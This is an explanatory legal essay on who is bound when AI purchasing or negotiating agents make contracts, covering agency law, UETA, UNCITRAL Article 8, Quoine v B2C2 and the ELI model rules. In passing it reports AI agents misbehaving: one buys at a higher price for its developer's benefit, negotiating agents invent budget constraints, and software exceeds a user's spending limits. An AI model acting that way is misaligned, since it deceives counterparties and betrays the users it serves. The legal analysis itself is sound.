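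Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted that Restatement, has stayed close to this position. According to Chopra, she told the 2012 symposium that the book's use of agency doctrine was "lively and ingenious" but not an exact fit. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews for Jotwell, she calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". She argues that it is not the legal agent of either, because it is not a person that could consent to the relationship or compensate a principal for losses. She also warns against borrowing the attractive parts of agency law without the rules that give them meaning.

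Under one of those rules, which users might not welcome, a principal normally counts as knowing whatever the agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. Chopra and White devote a chapter of their book to applying this rule to software. If the café's program processed a long document that mentioned a defect in the beans, the café might legally count as knowing about the defect even if no human there had read the document. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify litigation about opaque systems. Mik is more cautious because it is unclear what a neural network "knows" and hard to extract that knowledge.

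DeMott would still use apparent authority to some extent. A company that presents a tool to the public as able to deal on its behalf could be liable for the impression it created. Mik replies in Jotwell that the doctrine is redundant here, because the user of a tool is liable anyway. The doctrine also may not apply, since it requires the counterparty to perceive both an agent and a principal. A customer dealing with Amazon's shopping bot probably thinks of it as Amazon, and when two programs deal with each other, nobody perceives anything at the time. Mik is probably right that a court doesn't need apparent authority to hold a company to its chatbot's ordinary promises. The doctrine is more useful as a limit, because it lets the court ask whether a customer could reasonably have believed an extraordinary promise.

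The law professor Andrea Matwyshyn challenged the book's chapter on contracts at the symposium. Chopra acknowledged that her criticisms had force, but argued that treating a program as distinct from the people who build or deploy it would improve economic incentives. Presumably this is partly because a counterparty who knows the user will always pay has no reason to question a strange order. But the same distinction gives users an excuse. Seng and Tan write that many people support the agency theory mainly because they want to free users from responsibility for a program's unplanned behaviour, which Seng and Tan do not consider a good reason.

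### What later writers keep

More recent work often borrows from agency law without claiming that software meets the legal definition of an agent. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, argues that courts should treat programs that negotiate as "constructive agents", meaning agents for the purpose of forming contracts although they are not persons. The company using the program would then be bound if it authorised the deal beforehand or ratified it afterwards. A company ratifies a deal if it knows about the deal and accepts its benefits or otherwise affirms it. Scholz expects companies to be bound mostly by ratification when nobody can predict what a program will decide. Scholz suggests three kinds of evidence that a company meant to be bound: human approval of each transaction, insurance against the program's unpredictability, and a second program that reports on the first in real time.

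Ratification explains the weekend purchases rather well. The staff who accepted the goods on Monday ratified the purchases, but they did not ratify a clause they had never noticed. But if the café is not bound until someone there affirms the order, it can wait to see whether coffee prices fall, and the roaster cannot safely ship in the meantime. Ratification is also hard to reconcile with UETA, under which a contract can exist before any human knows about it.

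Scholz's approach can work against users. A hacker once used the code of the DAO, an investment fund run by software, to take investors' money. Scholz argues that the code could bind the investors as their agent, so they should not get the money back.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, addresses the problem of vague instructions. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent with such instructions must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to check. This would help with the instruction to find a decent phone, though every question takes up some of the time that the software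 was supposed to save.

An agent can act within its authority and still fail its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so the contract is binding under either answer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which also forbids an agent to help the other side or misuse the principal's confidential information.

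In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee argues that developers exert persistent and largely hidden influence over software that supposedly acts for its user, and that agency law's existing tools don't deal with this adequately. Lee would rework those tools rather than abandon them. Kolt would adapt the duty of loyalty, for example by requiring AI agents to disclose conflicts of interest. But Kolt doubts that the usual means of keeping agents loyal, such as profit shares and penalties, will work. These influence people because people care about money, and a program may not. In practice, the duty would probably have to fall on the developer.

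In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay separate the question of whether software has legal status from the question of who its actions are attributed to. They ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents. One was instructed to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect the company's intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds. The agreements included terms that appeared in neither side's instructions, and the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to strengthen their positions.

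For Gervais and Nay, these results support holding users to the deals. A principal who gives a human agent broad discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, and generally answers for false statements the agent makes within that authority. The experiment shows that open-ended instructions normally produce unplanned terms, so a user can hardly call those terms a freak accident. The results are less reassuring about the quality of the bargains, because a good human negotiator sometimes walks away and these programs never did.

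Gervais and Nay reject personhood for software because it would shift blame from people who have real control to software that no court can usefully fine. Critics may say that attributing intentions to software amounts to treating it as a person. Gervais and Nay reply that a court can attribute intentions for one legal purpose at a time, that a human or company remains responsible, and that the software gains no right to own property or sue. Their position is close to the instrument theory in most cases, but they keep a limit from agency law. They read UETA and E-SIGN as upholding a program's contracts only when it acted within its authorised scope, a condition that section 14 of UETA does not state.

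## When the software agrees to something its user did not want

Suppose the café's owner tells her software to buy up to 50 kilograms of coffee at no more than $20 a kilo, so she expects to spend at most $1,000. The software might buy 50 kg at $19 a kilo and accept the roaster's terms of sale, which nobody at the café reads. It might instead buy 500 kg at $20 a kilo, for $10,000. Or it might buy 50 kg of ordinary beans at $2,000 a kilo, for $100,000.

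### Three orders under four rules

Under a strict version of the instrument rule, all three orders bind the café, regardless of the owner's limits or the absurd price.

Under the objective theory, whether an order binds the café depends on how it would look to a reasonable roaster. An order for 50 kg at $19 looks like any other, so it binds even if the terms went unread, just as a signed contract binds someone who didn't read it. No reasonable roaster would think a café meant to pay $2,000 a kilo for beans that sell for about $20, so that order does not bind. It is unclear whether the 500 kg order binds, because the price is normal and some cafés do buy that much.

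Agency law starts with actual authority. The $19 order is within the owner's instructions, and permission to buy coffee ordinarily includes permission to accept the usual terms of sale. The other two orders exceed her instructions, so they bind the café only if the software had apparent authority. If the café had paid for several earlier orders of 500 kg, that would be enough to create apparent authority for the second order. It is hard to imagine a café doing anything to suggest that its software may pay a hundred times the market price.

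Article 8 of the Model Law deals specifically with unexpected actions, although it is optional even for a legislature that adopts the rest. It starts from the principle, as UNCITRAL explains, that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. It then makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty "is not entitled to rely on that action" when two conditions are both met, judged on all the circumstances:

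- the user "could not reasonably have expected the action"; and
- the counterparty "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the user did not expect it.

The $19 order fails the first condition because the owner could easily have expected it, so the roaster can rely on the order. The $2,000 order meets both conditions. The 500 kg order probably meets the first, so the outcome depends on what the roaster should have known.

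The table assumes that someone at the roaster sees the order before accepting it.

| Rule | 50 kg at $19 | 500 kg at $20 | 50 kg at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instrument rule | Binds | Binds | Binds |
| Objective theory | Binds | Binds if the roaster could reasonably think the café meant it | Does not bind |
| Agency law | Binds (actual authority) | Binds only with apparent authority | Does not bind |
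| Article 8 | Binds | Binds unless the roaster knew or should have known that the café did not expect it | Does not bind |

A strange clause in the unread terms might not bind the café, even though the $19 purchase does. Suppose the clause made the café pay for the roaster's losses, like the one in Hoffman's weekend example. Permission to accept the usual terms would not include accepting that clause. Article 8 could also remove the clause and leave the rest of the contract in place, since UNCITRAL expects the article to apply to particular terms as well as whole contracts. Only the strict rule would clearly hold the café to the clause.

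Whether the café is bound by the 500 kg order depends mostly on the history between the two businesses. If the café has bought about 50 kg every month for two years, the order looks like it has an extra zero by mistake, and the roaster ought to ask about it. If the café is a new customer, the roaster has little reason to be suspicious, and under the objective theory the café would probably have to pay. Agency law is slightly more favorable to the new customer, because apparent authority must come from something the café did, and a message from the software saying it may buy 500 kg would not count. But a court could decide that the café did enough by connecting the software to the roaster's ordering system and giving it a bank card.

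The first condition of article 8 could also cause trouble for users. It concerns what the café could reasonably have expected, and information about how the software works is relevant to this. A café that knows about test results like those Gilbert + Tobin reported will struggle to argue that it could not have expected its own software to ignore a limit.

### Who bears the loss

Chopra and White compared the theories in 2004 by asking who ends up with the loss when software behaves erratically. Suppose the roaster has roasted and delivered the 500 kg and the café refuses to pay. Under the strict rule, the café must pay the full $10,000 and then try to recover the excess from the developer. Under the objective theory, the café must pay only if the roaster could reasonably believe that the café had agreed.

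If the software is a legal agent, the café can reject an order outside both the software's actual and apparent authority. The roaster then has no claim against the software, because software is not a legal person. Chopra and White suggested that the roaster might still have a product liability claim against the developer. If the software were a legal person, the roaster could sue it instead, and the software might then sue its developer.

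The amount at stake is usually less than the price. The roaster can take the coffee back and sell it to someone else, though roasted beans go stale and it will have paid for delivery. Chopra and White thought the choice between the theories depended on which side ought to carry the risk, and they left that question to the economics of law. In the coffee example, the café could easily have prevented the 500 kg order by putting a $1,000 limit on the card, while the roaster would have had to know the café's business to spot the mistake. The $2,000 order is different because anyone at the roaster who glanced at it would have noticed the problem. That favours a rule under which the café pays for errors that look like ordinary orders and the roaster cannot profit from obvious ones.

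### Errors under UETA

American law does not apply the strict rule in full, because UETA leaves the law of mistake in place. Section 10 also protects individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose the owner orders on the roaster's website herself and types 500 instead of 50. If the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the order. To do so, she must promptly tell the roaster that she made an error and did not intend the order, take reasonable steps to return the coffee, and not have used or benefited from it.

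A seller can remove this right by providing a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage, but the roaster cannot exclude the rule in its terms of sale. Section 10 does not apply in New York, which has its own electronic signature law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The same rule does not help the owner if her own software orders the 500 kg, because it covers only human errors and the official comment classes an electronic agent's mistake as a "system error". The rule probably doesn't help her even if she accidentally typed 500 into her own shopping assistant, since she was not dealing with the roaster's software when she made the error.

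Under Section 10, the café can also avoid the order if the two businesses had agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, the café followed it, and the roaster did not but would have caught the error by doing so. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies.

Under the general American rule, a party can escape a contract because of its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The café could probably escape the $2,000 order even in a state that treats software as a tool. The 500 kg order would again depend on what the roaster could have known. But the rule does not protect a party that took the risk of the mistake, and a roaster could argue that the café did so by using software it knew to be unreliable.

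### *Quoine v. B2C2*

The law of mistake usually depends on what people knew, so it is hard to apply when no person was involved in the deal. A leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program stopped working. Over six days the offers on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed Ethereum as borrowers who might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

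The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum, so that the software could keep running if those offers disappeared. Thirteen trades went through at or just below that price, about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 Bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for 309 Ethereum. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible.

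Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party should have known and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

Four of the five judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew as the programmer, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They found that he was not trying to take advantage. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he learned of the breakdown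 only after the trades. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. He thought any such trader would see a fundamental error at once. Boonen evidently did, because he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, B2C2 should not keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as an error, when reversing the trades would harm nobody who had relied on them.

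The majority's approach gives traders certainty, but it could produce a strange result for the $2,000 coffee. If the roaster's own program accepted that order overnight, nobody at the roaster saw the price. Whoever programmed it to accept any offer above the list price was probably not thinking about mistaken buyers. The café might then have to pay, even though a human roaster would have known that something was wrong. The café could reply that the programs in *Quoine* worked as their programmers intended, while its own software did not follow its instructions. Article 8 is similarly unclear about what a roaster who saw nothing "could reasonably be expected to have known". Mance's test avoids this problem because it is based on what a reasonable person who knew the facts would think.

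The majority's reasoning may also not apply to present-day AI. It relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. Such a program does only what its programmer set it to do, so a court can work back from the output to the programmer's state of mind. This made sense for B2C2 because Boonen had personally chosen the 10 Bitcoin figure. But nobody chose the café's price of $2,000 a kilo. The engineers who built the AI model had never heard of the café, and the owner had told the model to pay no more than $20. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

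But determinism is probably the wrong place to draw the line. A developer can switch off the random element in a language model, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, and still be unable to predict that answer. It matters more whether anyone foresaw the kind of deal the software made. One part of the majority's test would work for unpredictable software, because it also counts what the people running a program learn before it makes the contract. A roaster that noticed AI buyers overpaying, and left its sales program running to profit from them, could lose the right to enforce those sales.

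### Recovering the money

A café that has to pay for the 500 kg will probably try to recover the money from the developer. Chopra and White expected that users could often do this, either under their contract with the software's designer or under product liability law. In practice, neither route is promising. Software companies' standard terms commonly disclaim responsibility for errors and limit damages to what the customer has recently paid. If the café pays $30 a month and the limit is a year's fees, it can recover at most $360 of its $9,000. Courts are also more willing to strike out harsh terms for consumers than for businesses like the café.

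Product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. But it compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble excludes liability for purely financial loss. Overspending on coffee is a purely financial loss, so the directive would not help the café or a consumer in the same position. A consumer might have a claim under separate EU rules if the software did not do what the contract promised, but those rules leave damages to national law.

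The user might also ask a bank or card company to reverse the payment. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit, so the result again depends on whether the software had authority. The rule for consumers' bank accounts and debit cards is less generous here, because if a consumer gives someone else the means of access to an account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. Both rules also refer to a person other than the account holder, so if the software is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant, the bank can argue that the user made the payment herself.

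EU law lets consumers reclaim a card payment they authorised, but only if the authorisation left the exact amount open and the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who gave a shopping assistant general permission to use a card might qualify, although the bank could reply that the assistant approved the exact price. A refund does not decide whether there is a contract. If the 500 kg order binds the café, the roaster can still sue for the price after the card company has taken the money back.

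### The European Law Institute's rules and draft terms

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, adopted its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. They cover the design and supply of the digital assistants that consumers use to shop, the contracts these assistants make, and suppliers' liability to third parties. They have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

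The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) reports that Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. It also records a concern about whether this is fair to traders, which is understandable because a trader usually can't see what the consumer told the assistant. Article 8 of the Model Law addresses this concern by protecting a trader who had no reason to know of the problem. Making suppliers liable to third parties could also help, because a trader who loses a sale could then sue the supplier.

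Businesses can settle some of these questions by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Two companies could put these terms in a framework contract, much as companies using early ordering systems relied on interchange agreements. A trading platform could also put them in its rules.

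The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them could decide who pays for the 500 kg. One covers anything outside the limits written into the contract. If the café and the roaster had agreed on a maximum of 50 kg per order, the larger order would be unexpected, and the roaster would have known the limit. Another depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, which leaves them with much the same argument as before. The third covers anything outside the limits that the user set in the software in accordance with the contract. This could favour the café even if the roaster had never seen its 50 kg limit. A further term reduces the risk of hidden limits by making each party promise that its software's settings match any limits in the contract.

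The parties can also agree on a list of software each may use. They could agree that a café using an unlisted program must accept the deals it makes and compensate the roaster for any resulting losses. They could also agree that the café would then lose the right to object that an outcome was unexpected.

Such terms help only if they become part of the contract. Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", which describes the trades with B2C2 well. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine could not rely on the statement because it had not given the exchange's users sufficient notice of it.
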